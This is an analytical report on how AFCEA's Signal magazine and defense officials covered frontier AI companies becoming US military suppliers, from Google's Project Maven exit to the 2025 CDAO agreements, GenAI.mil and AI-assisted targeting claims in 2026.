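# Signal magazine's coverage of frontier AI companies entering the US defense market

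## What is Signal, and whose views does it carry?

Signal is the monthly magazine and news site of AFCEA International, a membership association for people who buy, run and sell military communications, computing and intelligence technology. It has no connection with the messaging app. Its readers include military officers, civilian officials and executives at the companies that supply them, so it is a useful source on how the defense world received frontier AI companies, a new kind of supplier.

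Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The four relevant here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone video with AI, after its employees protested in 2018. By 2025 all four companies had contracts with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the military's adoption of AI. The office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). "Department of War" is the current administration's name for the Defense Department, and recent Signal articles use it too.

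The companies brought usage policies, which are published or contractual rules on what customers may do with a model. These rules caused enough trouble that by February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, was preparing to meet Anthropic's chief executive about them (Klepper, Ott and Toropin, 2026, *Hegseth to meet with Anthropic CEO as safe AI principles collide*). How far Signal can show the defense audience's reaction to these events depends on who owns the magazine, who pays for it and whose views it publishes.

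### An association of buyers and sellers

AFCEA has brought together the military and industry from the start. Maj. Gen. Harry Ingles, Brig. Gen. David Sarnoff and a group of industry leaders founded it in May 1946 as the Army Signal Association. Sarnoff was also running the Radio Corporation of America at the time. The present initials come from a later name, the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association. AFCEA reports more than 30,000 individual members, more than 1,700 corporate members and about 140 chapters in over 30 countries in a recent brochure, *Empowering Innovation. Connecting Leaders. Advancing Global Security*.

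AFCEA's last three presidents have been retired three-star officers. Suppliers also hold seats in its leadership. A 2024 version of AFCEA's *International Officers* lists executive committee members from SAIC, BAE Systems, Leonardo and Verizon, and one from Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm that Google bought in 2022.

AFCEA is a business league for tax purposes, the same category as a chamber of commerce. ProPublica's *Armed Forces Communications And Electronics Association*, a digest of its tax filings, shows revenue of $26.1 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. None of it came from donations, and about 91% came from "program services", which Cause IQ's *Program areas at AFCEA* lists as publications, membership and roughly 15 events a year. The summary figures do not separate the three, but the pandemic years suggest that events bring in the most. Program revenue fell from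 $17.4 million in fiscal 2019 to $10.4 million in fiscal 2021, when large conferences had mostly stopped, and doubled the year after. Subscriptions and membership dues would be unlikely to change that much.

AFCEA markets its events as a sales channel. Its *Why Exhibit and Sponsor at TechNet Cyber in 2026?* offers companies the chance to "unlock lucrative sales prospects" at a conference of more than 5,000 cybersecurity professionals. Floor space there cost corporate members $60 a square foot and non-members $70, so a standard ten-by-ten-foot booth cost a member of ordinary size at least $6,000. Government and military staff pay no registration fee at AFCEA's conferences. Sponsors can also buy a keynote, a panel and a theater session, which AFCEA's *TechNet Cyber Supporting Partner Opportunities* lists under the heading "Thought Leadership & Influence".

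Companies therefore pay to be in a room with military buyers, and Signal then reports on what the buyers said there. This gives AFCEA reasons to keep both groups comfortable. It could lose a keynote speaker at a future conference if a story embarrassed a general, or an exhibitor if a story harshly criticized a supplier. This incentive does not show that AFCEA has ever killed an article. AFCEA promises "accurate, unbiased and ethical reporting" in *SIGNAL Media*, but its mission statement in *About SIGNAL Media* ends by referring companies to the advertising rates to see how Signal can help "achieve your marketing objectives".

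AFCEA's *Patron Listing*, which introduces an event's sponsors, carries a disclaimer that the Defense Intelligence Agency does not endorse the association. The Army attaches the same wording to another event. Officials who speak at AFCEA events are also not endorsing the companies there by appearing.

### Who reads it

The best public source on Signal's readers is the Media Planner, AFCEA's brochure for advertisers. The *2026 Media Planner* (2026) lists an average circulation of 33,500 for fiscal 2025, print and digital combined. The *2025 Media Planner* (2025) lists 31,250 for the year before, and the *2020 Media Planner* (2020) lists an audited 28,062.

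These are small numbers, and AFCEA's pitch to advertisers rests on who the readers are. Of the active-duty military readers, half are officers and a third are enlisted. Of the industry readers, 34% have retired from the military or government and do similar work in the private sector, and 20% are chief executives, presidents or vice presidents. These percentages apply within each group and don't show how large the groups are relative to each other. A web version, AFCEA's *SIGNAL Media Planner*, doesn't limit the officer figure to military readers. It lists 50% as "active duty military officers", which would make them half of all readers, a much larger claim.

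In a 2020 survey, nearly two-thirds of Signal's readers said they took part in buying decisions, and 20% were evaluating or buying AI products. The survey came two years before ChatGPT, so those products were almost certainly not frontier models. The published results cover what readers buy and what they think of the magazine, but not what they think of AI companies or their safety rules.

### What the different kinds of article can show

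Conference reports matter most for this subject. These are news stories based mainly on what speakers said at an event, often one that AFCEA itself organized. AFCEA's *DISA Reiterates Agency Needs and How Industry Can Help*, a typical example, covers a lunch at AFCEA's Washington chapter. Leaders of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's network infrastructure, told companies there what the agency wanted from them. The reporter admits that "the drumbeat might not have been new" but considers the message worth repeating.

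A report like this is good evidence of what a named official was willing to tell suppliers in public, but weak evidence about anyone else. The organizers choose the speakers, who tend to be senior and know that potential contractors are listening, and nobody polls the audience. If an official at an AFCEA event complains about an AI company's usage policy, the report alone doesn't show whether that complaint is common among Signal's readers, rare, or something most of them have never thought about.

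Signal's coverage also depends on which remarks its editors pick out. AFCEA and the Intelligence and National Security Alliance held a joint intelligence summit in August 2026, and INSA (2026) collected the press coverage. Breaking Defense and Nextgov both ran headlines about the National Security Agency wanting access to "all" AI models. None of Signal's eight headlines mentions AI. They cover the Golden Dome missile defense program, drones, quantum computing, the pace of intelligence work and, in two cases, government purchasing. The articles may well discuss AI, but Signal gave the government's access to commercial models less prominence than other outlets did, even though the story came from an event AFCEA co-hosted.

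Staff features are more reliable as reporting, because the writer picks the question and can call people who disagree. AFCEA's *Awards Earned* lists a 2024 writing prize for one of them, "Disinformation in the Age of AI", by Nuray Taylor and Diego Laje. The features run alongside themes that AFCEA announces to advertisers in advance. In the blurb for one 2026 theme, "AI-Driven Warfare", AFCEA expects AI to give the military "a strategic advantage that revolutionizes cyber warfare". A reporter could write a skeptical article under that heading, but the premise is that the military will use AI, which leaves mainly the question of how.

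Signal also runs contributed columns, including "Disruptive by Design", which is open to AFCEA's "emerging leaders", its early-career members. Columns can be franker than what officials say on stage, and they probably come closer than anything else in the magazine to giving the views of ordinary members. But each column is one author's opinion, and the author's employer may have something to sell.

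Signal also publishes content that companies pay for. In 2026, a "special interest editorial" costs $16,500. One of Signal's professional writers produces a two-page article on a topic the company chooses. For $6,825, a Signal journalist interviews a company's executives on video, and a summary article goes up on the Signal website. Online sponsored content costs $1,900. Under AFCEA's terms, the publisher must approve the material, and the advertiser then has final approval. These pieces are decent evidence of what a supplier wants military customers to believe, but they don't show that the customers believe it. The executive interviews call for the most care because a staff journalist conducts them and the summaries appear on the same site as the news.

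### AI companies at AFCEA's own events

At least one frontier AI company, OpenAI, is on the program for AFCEA's 2026 Spring Intelligence Symposium, scheduled for April 28 and 29 in Springfield, Virginia. AFCEA's speaker list includes Joe Larson, OpenAI's vice president and head of government; Chris Brose, president of the weapons maker Anduril; and Robert Malpass, the Pentagon's deputy chief AI officer. Six of the 16 speakers come from investment firms or banks, and only two are serving officials. GovEvents' *AFCEA International* lists topics including private capital and "Data & Artificial Intelligence", subtitled "From advantage to dependency". The symposium is classified, which sharply limits what Signal or anyone else can report from it about how intelligence officials and OpenAI talk to each other.

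Anthropic, Google and xAI are not on that list. Neither they nor OpenAI appear among the speakers at the August summit, even though its last plenary was titled "From Frontier to Field" and featured Cameron Stanley, then head of the CDAO. Stanley was also listed as a speaker at an AFCEA luncheon in May about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. GovEvents' *Operationalizing Agentic AI* lists the "alignment of large and small language models" among the luncheon's topics. The other listed speakers were two Army officials and an executive from Circadence, a cyber-training company.

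At TechNet Cyber in June, the Defense Information Systems Agency asked companies how they govern AI agents, warning that industry "lacks mature standards for agent interoperability, secure integration and governance". More than a dozen companies responded in AFCEA's *2026 TechNet Cyber Innovation Showcase* (2026). Most were security vendors, software firms and contractors, including Okta, ServiceNow and Booz Allen Hamilton. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not among them. The closest to a frontier AI company was Wiz, a cloud security company that Google had agreed to buy in 2025.

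The 2026 programs suggest that the people discussing AI on AFCEA's open stages were mostly officials and representatives of established vendors, and only occasionally came from the companies that build the models. These absences are not enough to infer a boycott. Anthropic's head of cyber and national security policy, Rob Bair, was due to speak alongside Larson at a different security forum at the US Capitol in May, according to *2026 National Cyber Innovation Forum Convenes Top Leaders* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute. AFCEA and its chapters also hold hundreds of events a year, and a few speaker lists don't show who rented booths or paid for sponsorships at the rest. Frontier models can also reach the exhibit floor inside the products of contractors and cloud providers.

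### What is open to non-members

Much of Signal's reporting is free to read online, including conference reports such as the one on DISA's lunch. The site groups these reports by event, as in SIGNAL Media's *TechNet Cyber 2025 Coverage*. AFCEA members get the magazine at no extra charge. In 2025, subscribers paid $50 a year for the digital edition, which requires a login, or $80 for print. The free material therefore probably leans toward conference reports, which depend more than other articles on what officials chose to say.

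It also leans toward the recent past. Searches of the open web turn up Signal articles on frontier AI from 2026, but searches by event name have found none devoted to the Maven protests, OpenAI's 2024 change to its policy on military use, the defense partnerships AI companies formed that year, the 2025 CDAO contracts, or the Anthropic dispute. Signal may have covered any of these events in print, behind the login, or in a few paragraphs of an article about something else.

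## How did Signal and defense officials respond when Google left Project Maven?

Defense officials responded publicly and often to Google's exit from Project Maven, including once on stage at an AFCEA conference. Signal's response is harder to find. The magazine published many articles about AI in the months after Google's decision, but the open-access ones mainly cover how the military could use the technology and contain little about companies that might refuse to supply it.

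### What Google built and why its employees objected

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up Maven in April 2017 because drones were filming far more than people could watch. Hiring another 1,000 analysts was not realistic, according to *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude*, Trajectory Magazine's profile of the program under Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan. Maven started with video from tactical and medium-altitude drones, including the MQ-9 Reaper, which also carries missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that these aircraft played a major part in the war against the Islamic State.

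Google won its share of the work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The Intercept reported that the company used this arrangement to hide its role. Executives played down the contract as worth $9 million, though Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Its software picked out objects such as trucks in drone video so that analysts could find them faster. *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) reported that Google confirmed its involvement on March 6, 2018, after Gizmodo broke the story.

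By April 4, more than 3,100 Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter said Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy against ever building "warfare technology", according to Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. The Next Web puts the final count at roughly 4,000 signatures and at least 12 resignations. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter. The Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, petitioned Amazon, Microsoft and IBM not to take over the work, but the petition had only 300 signatures by late July, according to C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018).

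The employees' argument holds even if Google never built an autonomous weapon, because an air strike starts with somebody finding a target. Software that finds more objects faster makes more strikes possible. The engineers who wrote it have no say in which strikes follow, but they have contributed to any that are wrong. One former employee told the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, that colleagues quickly connected the work to "enabling targeted killing", and that the people who had to build such things felt "morally complicit". Critics also worried about the longer term, because software that reliably recognizes objects is also a component of weapons that choose their own targets. A critic quoted in the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* expected such weapons to arrive much sooner if Google backed the development of their components.

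Google yielded on June 1, when Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff that the company would finish the 18-month contract in March 2019 and not renew it. Six days later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, recorded that he also promised to keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. The wording of the principles might not have excluded Maven, since a defender could argue that the principal purpose of labeling video is to understand it.

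In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a much larger Pentagon deal, the JEDI cloud computing contract, worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked government certifications for parts of the job. Google kept the weapons pledge until 2025.

### What officials thought had gone wrong

Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* describes frustration, distress and some anger inside the department over Google's departure, even though Maven involved very little money by Pentagon standards, about $70 million in 2017. It also published the contents of an internal memo, sent to about 50 officials on June 28, which read, "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative."

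More than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over from Google, but officials doubted that those firms had the right people. Chris Lynch, who ran the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team of technologists, argued that the military would use AI whatever Google did. Without the best engineers, he said, it would get a "far less capable product" that could put troops in danger. Shanahan also said in 2019 that the Pentagon couldn't reach its AI goals without the largest technology companies, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon To Be More Transparent With AI Program Objectives, JAIC Director Says*.

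Work, who had left government by then, made the moral case against Google. Tadjdeh reports in *Google Versus The Pentagon* that he accused the company's employees of creating an "enormous moral hazard". He seems to have meant that refusing to help also has victims, rather than the economists' sense of taking risks because somebody else will bear the losses. Maven's data "might save 500 Americans, or 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians", he said. This is a better argument than most of what officials offered, because it accepts the employees' premise that engineers share responsibility for what their work leads to. But the 500 people were hypothetical, and Work was defending a program he had founded. Whether faster video analysis saves lives on balance depends on how many strikes follow and how accurate they are, and a Google engineer had no way to check either.

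He and others also brought up China. Google had an AI center there, and Work warned that the Chinese military could use whatever commercial companies developed. Gen. Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in November 2018 that he had "a hard time" with companies that pursued the Chinese market and then turned down the US military. Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, later replied that its business in China was limited to advertising and support for an open source platform. Google may have been inconsistent, but that has no bearing on whether its employees were right about drone strikes.

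Shanahan, by then director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a forerunner of the CDAO, gave his own account on March 27, 2019, in a keynote at AFCEA's summit on AI and machine learning. Nextgov's *DOD AI chief* (2019) reported that he blamed "grave misperceptions" about what the military was building. He said some people imagined that the Pentagon had a "free-will agent AGI" in a basement somewhere that would "roam indiscriminately across the battlefield". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can match people at most intellectual tasks.) He said the conversation with industry had gone wrong largely because of such assumptions, and that more transparency would help.

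In the same talk he declined to describe a large new project for fiscal 2020, except to link it to competition with rival powers. By September he had named the center's biggest priority for that year as "AI for maneuver and fires", which included swarming systems and target development, according to ExecutiveGov (2019). "Fires" is the military's word for attacks with artillery, missiles and similar weapons. This was probably the project he had declined to describe in March. If so, he called for openness in his AFCEA talk when he was not yet ready to discuss his center's work on targeting.

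### Was Maven a weapon?

Shanahan discussed the subject again in November 2019, at an event held by a congressional commission on AI. He said the Pentagon had been "very pleased" with Google's work, but "we lost the narrative very quickly". Critics had labeled Maven a weapons program although it was not aimed at developing a weapon, according to Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon*.

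He was right in a narrow sense. Maven's algorithms tagged objects in video, and people familiar with the program told the Center for Public Integrity that the software neither selected targets nor ordered strikes. But other accounts said its purpose was to help the military find targets. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon wanted bidders to help analysts interpret drone images "to better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State". The Congressional Research Service (2018) described Maven as a way of integrating AI "into combat" by identifying insurgent targets. In the trade press, Aviation Week's *Why Pentagon And Silicon Valley Find Working Together Hard* described it as an effort to help unmanned combat aircraft "find and fix targets". Work himself called video analysis the "absolute least objectionable" use of AI that the Pentagon could find, but then conceded that "it might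 end up with us taking a shot".

Maven helped the military find people to attack, though it was not itself a weapon. Shanahan's reply rebuts the belief that Google was building autonomous killers, but it doesn't answer the employees who objected to helping with targeting at all, and who had understood the program well enough. Describing the episode as a lost "narrative" treated it as a public relations failure, when at least part of it was a real disagreement about what engineers should be willing to build.

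The Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, to draft ethical principles for military AI. Joshua Marcuse, the board's executive director, set out to recruit critics for the discussion and called their concerns "really valid and legitimate". He also said the military would not "sit on the sidelines", and he did not expect the board to change the existing policy on autonomous weapons.

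Google was already returning to defense work. Walker said at the same November 2019 event that leaving Maven had been a "discrete" decision and that the company was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, health care and deepfake detection. Employees have since had less success opposing military contracts, and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes their leverage as limited.

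### What Signal published

Before the protests, Signal had told its readers that the military depended on companies with other priorities. In *Challenges Loom, Opportunities Abound*, a January 2018 preview of the year, AFCEA's president wrote that government organizations could not keep up with technological change alone (Shea, 2018). A few weeks later Ryan Tseng, then chief executive of the military drone company Shield AI, said on a conference panel that the best AI talent worked for large technology firms and that these people "do not currently concern themselves with defense". AFCEA's *Constrained Brains No Match for Machines* reported his advice to entice them.

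The magazine's contents lists show steady interest in AI after Google's decision. AFCEA's *July 2018* (2018) includes "Hands-Off Weaponry Requires Hands-On Planning", with a subtitle about the need for military leaders to recognize the "ramifications" of AI in war. AFCEA's *September 2018* (2018) lists an item on soldiers and AI as "battle buddies", and AFCEA's *October 2018* (2018) lists one on AI in the command post, alongside a president's commentary called "Watch China". AFCEA's *January 2019* (2019) opens with a group of articles on commercial cloud computing, three months after Google stopped pursuing JEDI. AFCEA's *March 2019* (2019) leads with a section on AI. None of the titles or subtitles in these five issues mentions Google or Maven.

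*Artificial Intelligence Will Change Human Value(s)*, the lead feature of *Signal*'s AI section in March 2019, lists Google first among the industry's leaders but doesn't mention that the company had just walked away from a military AI contract. A few paragraphs later, it says that Maven "originally developed AI for battlefield drone strikes". That is blunter than anything Shanahan would have accepted, and AFCEA's own magazine published it in the same month he told AFCEA's summit about misperceptions. The feature doesn't seem to treat the statement as controversial. It does raise ethical questions, including who is liable when an algorithm causes harm and whether government should regulate AI, but it presents them as questions for society in general.

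Signal articles that discussed weapons mostly treated human control as enough to settle the matter. In August 2018, two months after Google's announcement, Terry Halvorsen, a Samsung executive and former Pentagon chief information officer, contributed a column. AFCEA's *There Are Two Sides to the AI Coin* separated good AI, which searches "huge amounts of imagery" and leaves the final decision to a person, from bad AI, which cuts the person out. The first description fits Maven closely, although he mentions neither Maven nor Google. He listed better targeting under both, "to spare lives" with good AI and for "higher kill ratios" with bad AI. The Google employees could have cited this overlap in their favor, since whoever builds the software can't control which of the two it becomes. Halvorsen concluded that nobody could stop the technology or legislate where people used it.

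In early 2019, AFCEA's *DARPA to Tackle Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a preview of a conference held by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, overstated the Pentagon's policy on human control of weapons, the issue that worried the protesters. It told Signal's readers that Defense Department policy "requires a human in the loop for any lethal action". The policy actually called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it left undefined and that confused even Pentagon officials, as the Center for Public Integrity had reported. The policy allowed AI in any weapons system, but a weapon that could initiate deadly action by itself needed a special review by three senior officials before purchase.

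Other contributors thought the military's own slowness was the problem. *Bringing AI to Bear on the Battlefield* (Chenault, Kinner and Warner, February 2019) said the Defense Department was years behind and needed to get ahead of "industrial partners and adversaries". Its subtitle, "Slaughterbots not included", makes a joke of a 2017 film that campaigners had used to warn about autonomous weapons. Later that year Lawrence, a retired Army general at the consulting firm Accenture, advised program managers to start small, retrain staff and find experienced partners (*AI Is Ready Now, and the Defense Department Must Get Ready*). Accenture sells that kind of partnership. She listed better target recognition among the benefits of AI but did not discuss ethics or the chance that a partner might refuse.

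Other association magazines covered the dispute directly. National Defense, which belongs to a trade association for military contractors, ran Tadjdeh's column "Google Versus The Pentagon: The Fallout". It leads with officials' fears of "disastrous effects" and devotes considerable space to Work's views, but also reports how many employees signed the letter and what they wanted. Trajectory Magazine, which serves the geospatial intelligence industry, covered the decision as news in "Google to Separate from Project Maven", with the employees' ethical concerns in the subtitle. Both magazines serve much the same mix of officials and suppliers as Signal, so if Signal did give the episode less attention, its ties to the defense industry can't be the whole explanation.

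## What did Signal tell readers as AI companies became military suppliers?

Signal mostly told its readers what officials and established vendors hoped to do with generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. Two of its 2026 conference reports cover the military's use of AI at some length, but neither discusses the limits that AI companies set on that use. Those limits had been shifting since January 2024, and the companies' own documents show many of the changes.

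### How the companies opened up to the military

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new policy prohibited using the service to harm oneself or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example. It no longer included the blanket ban on military use, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported two days later. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the January 10 update only as making the rules clearer and adding "more service-specific guidance".

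On paper, the old rule excluded military customers, while the new one allowed an army to use ChatGPT for payroll or to find software bugs, but not for weapons. OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the company wanted to build cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon research agency DARPA, but wouldn't say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as its product stayed out of weapons development "narrowly defined". She thought relying on that distinction would be disingenuous, because the command systems around a weapon are part of the weapon. Google's employees had made much the same point about Maven. Still, OpenAI may have given up less than it seems, since in 2023 it wouldn't say whether it would enforce the old ban.

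OpenAI (2024) said that by October two internal teams were reviewing each proposed national security use. The company suggested logistics, translation and studying civilian harm as suitable work.

Anthropic reached the military through companies that already had the necessary security approvals. On November 7, 2024, it and Palantir, a data analytics contractor, announced that US defense and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software, running on Amazon's cloud. Palantir hosted the models at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud security standard for information classified up to Secret. The companies promised to help officials make decisions in "time-sensitive situations" while "preserving their decision-making authorities", and they listed no prohibited uses. Palantir's main evidence that the product worked was that an insurer had cut an underwriting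 process from two weeks to three hours.

Palantir became the Pentagon's main channel for using Claude, Mathews (2026) reported in Fortune. This put a contractor between Anthropic and many of the people using its model. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reported that the partnership was later at the center of the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's restrictions.

OpenAI moved closer to combat on December 4, 2024, when it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to defend troops against drones. OpenAI's models would train on Anduril's data about drone threats and help operators "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". Anduril (2024) promised "robust oversight" and protocols "emphasizing trust and accountability", but did not say what the models would be barred from doing or who would decide to fire. OpenAI's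 policy still banned using its technology to develop or use weapons, but the company could argue that its models only interpreted sensor data and that shooting down a drone protects people, the sort of distinction Suchman had predicted in January.

In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The 2018 principles had also ruled out AI whose primary purpose was surveillance, as Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) noted. The new principles commit Google to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. *Responsible AI*, the Google post introducing them, cites global competition and a belief that democracies should lead in AI, but doesn't mention dropping the pledge. An employee could have shown that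 Google broke the old rule by identifying a weapons project, but it is much harder to show that Google has weighed benefits and risks wrongly, especially when the project is secret.

Searches by name found no open-access Signal article devoted to OpenAI's policy change or the Palantir agreement. It is unclear whether the magazine covered the Anduril partnership or Google's policy change.

*How Generative AI Improves Military Decision-Making*, an undated article in AFCEA's Signal, summarizes an interview with Leigh Madden, who runs Microsoft's national security business and is the only person quoted. He describes AI-driven war games, maintenance forecasts and software agents that watch networks for intruders, and says the technology is "not about replacing the human". He mentions "responsible AI principles" and "implementation-specific guardrails" but doesn't specify any. The article doesn't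 mention OpenAI, although Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company by early 2024 and resold its software. The interview belongs to Signal's Executive Video Series, apparently a format that AFCEA sells to companies, so it is better evidence of Microsoft's sales pitch than of what military readers thought.

### What the $200 million agreements were worth

On July 14, 2025, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies would build workflows for AI agents "across a variety of mission areas" (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025).

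The OpenAI award announced in July was the same one that the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) had listed a month earlier, under an agreement number ending in 0012. The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) doesn't list OpenAI. It lists 0013 for Google, 0014 for Anthropic and 0015 for AIQ Phase LLC, which by elimination must be xAI's contracting arm. There were therefore four agreements in total, and adding OpenAI's June award to the four announced in July counts it twice.

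All four are prototype "other transaction" agreements, which let the Pentagon pay for building and testing something without following most of the usual purchasing rules. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under each agreement, but only the money it obligates is legally committed. At signing, it obligated $1,999,998 to each company. The total was just under $8 million, or about 1% of the four ceilings' combined $800 million.

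The $200 million figure nevertheless made the headlines. Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported the smaller sum, but compared the award favorably with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which often run for many years and guarantee only a fraction of their headline value. The estimated completion date for OpenAI's agreement was only about a year away. The agreement has since come to resemble those other contracts. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had extended it to June 2027 and raised its recorded potential value by one dollar, while the total obligated was still about $2 million, according to the contract database entry HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*. The entry doesn't include any military spending on OpenAI's models outside this agreement.

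The Pentagon and OpenAI also described the work differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote about cyber defense and "administrative operations", such as improving health care for service members and their families. The Pentagon's notice covers "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI said every use had to follow its usage policies, and one of its officials told Breaking Defense that the policies prohibited developing or using weapons.

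Anthropic went further, presenting its "strict usage policies" as part of what made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. Seven months later, those policies had become a problem. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025) offered the Pentagon chips, agent software and secure data centers without stating any limits on their use. In its announcement, the CDAO credited the companies with research into AI's risks but did not mention their rules for customers.

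Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer who had also criticized OpenAI's 2024 change, objected that general commercial models pose a greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes. The AI Now Institute published her warning that the Pentagon was treating commercial origin as an advantage and ignoring known risks. Many of Signal's readers test, buy or connect such systems, so they would have had good reason to care about her argument. But searches by name turn up no open-access Signal article devoted to the awards.

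### Gemini at work, something better at home

Most Pentagon staff were more likely to use a frontier model through GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform, than through the prototype agreements. The platform launched on December 9, 2025, seven and a half years after Google left Maven, with a government version of Google's Gemini as its first model. The Pentagon promised to add other companies' models later. The platform was for civilians, contractors and military personnel, and handled sensitive but unclassified information. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) mentions free training and security certification, but does not mention any restrictions set by Google. More than 1.3 million people used the platform in its first five months, according to Pentagon figures reported by DW.

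Two months after the launch, the Navy's chief data and AI officer, Stuart Wagner, was still frustrated. "I think it's mind-blowing what I'm doing on my personal computer right now," he told a panel at WEST 2026, a naval conference in San Diego that AFCEA co-hosts. He said he couldn't do it, try it "or even show that" at the Department of War. He also thought senior leaders didn't understand what was coming within nine months.

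Wagner's complaint appears in AFCEA's *Artificial Intelligence May Affect Every Warfighting Function*. He wanted permission to combine military data with new tools that he described as "often untrusted and not yet accredited". His obstacle was therefore the Pentagon's own approval process, not a company's usage policy. The article doesn't name the software on his computer or explain why GenAI.mil fell short. It also doesn't include anyone from the offices that approve software, who might have defended keeping untested products away from Navy data.

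The other people quoted are two Marine officers and a Navy technical director. A fifth panelist, from Lockheed Martin, is named but not quoted, and nobody on the panel worked for a frontier AI company. Much of what they describe is office work or maintenance. Capt. Christopher Clark, the AI lead in a Marine Corps data office, said one command had used AI to write a course curriculum in 93% less time, and that the result was "actually a pretty good curriculum". He hoped AI could also scan surveillance video and flag the few minutes an analyst needed to see, which is close to Maven's original goal in 2017.

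Clark also said that AI was making human workflows faster, but that whether people would be "on the loop or in the loop" was "yet to be determined". A person in the loop has to approve each action, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in. In the same answer, Clark listed "fires" among the areas his team concentrated on. Signal had assured its readers in 2019 that Pentagon policy required a human in the loop for any lethal action. Now a Marine AI lead was treating the matter as open, at least for some uses. His answer deserved a follow-up question, but the article moves straight on to the curriculum.

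KPBS (2026), San Diego's public broadcaster, covered the same conference more skeptically, reporting that experts on panels "consistently struggled to make the use-case for the technology". According to Signal's subtitle, the experts struggled to name a military function that AI would not affect. Both accounts could be accurate, since people can easily believe that a technology will matter everywhere while finding it hard to show where it already does. In another of AFCEA's reports from WEST, Lt. Gen. Melvin Carter of the Marine Corps told people worried about their jobs that "the people who learn AI" would take those jobs.

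### A thousand targets a day

At the August 2026 intelligence summit, Cameron Stanley, then head of the CDAO, gave a more specific account of what AI had done in combat. Signal covered his account in AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*. INSA's roundup of the summit's press coverage omits this article, so Signal's summit coverage gave AI more prominence than the roundup's eight headlines suggest.

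Stanley said GenAI.mil had "recreated the entire generative AI experience" available outside the department. Eight months after the launch, Gemini was still the only model Signal listed on the platform, but ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were coming "very, very soon". Users would have the "exact same user experience" as the public, except that they could apply the models to government data. The article doesn't explain whether the same rules would also apply to them.

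OpenAI's current public policy bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" and requires approval for national security work, although the company can grant exceptions to particular partners. Buying weapons is a large part of the Pentagon's work, so a procurement officer reading Signal would need to know whether they could use ChatGPT to draft a missile contract, and under whose terms.

Stanley opened by saying that, according to the Army's artillery school at Fort Sill, a "core-level" fire support cell can handle about 13 to 14 targets a day. (He probably said "corps-level"; a corps is an Army formation of tens of thousands of soldiers.) He compared that with Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, where he put the pace at "more than 1,000 a day", then added, "I mean 13,000 in 38 days".

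Those two figures don't match, because 13,000 targets over 38 days is an average of about 342 a day, not 1,000. Stanley may have been correcting himself when he said "I mean", or he may have been thinking of the busiest days. Signal printed both numbers without comment, and a reader who remembers only the first will overestimate the average pace roughly threefold.

Even the lower figure doesn't support the comparison. The Fort Sill number is for one cell, while the 13,000 is apparently for a whole operation, in which many staffs could have worked on targets at once. Twenty-five cells working at the pace Fort Sill teaches would also handle about 340 targets a day, without new software. Measuring what AI contributed would require knowing how many cells took part and how quickly similar staffs had worked without it. Stanley also switched from "targets" to "tactical fires missions", which may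 differ, since a unit can fire at one target more than once.

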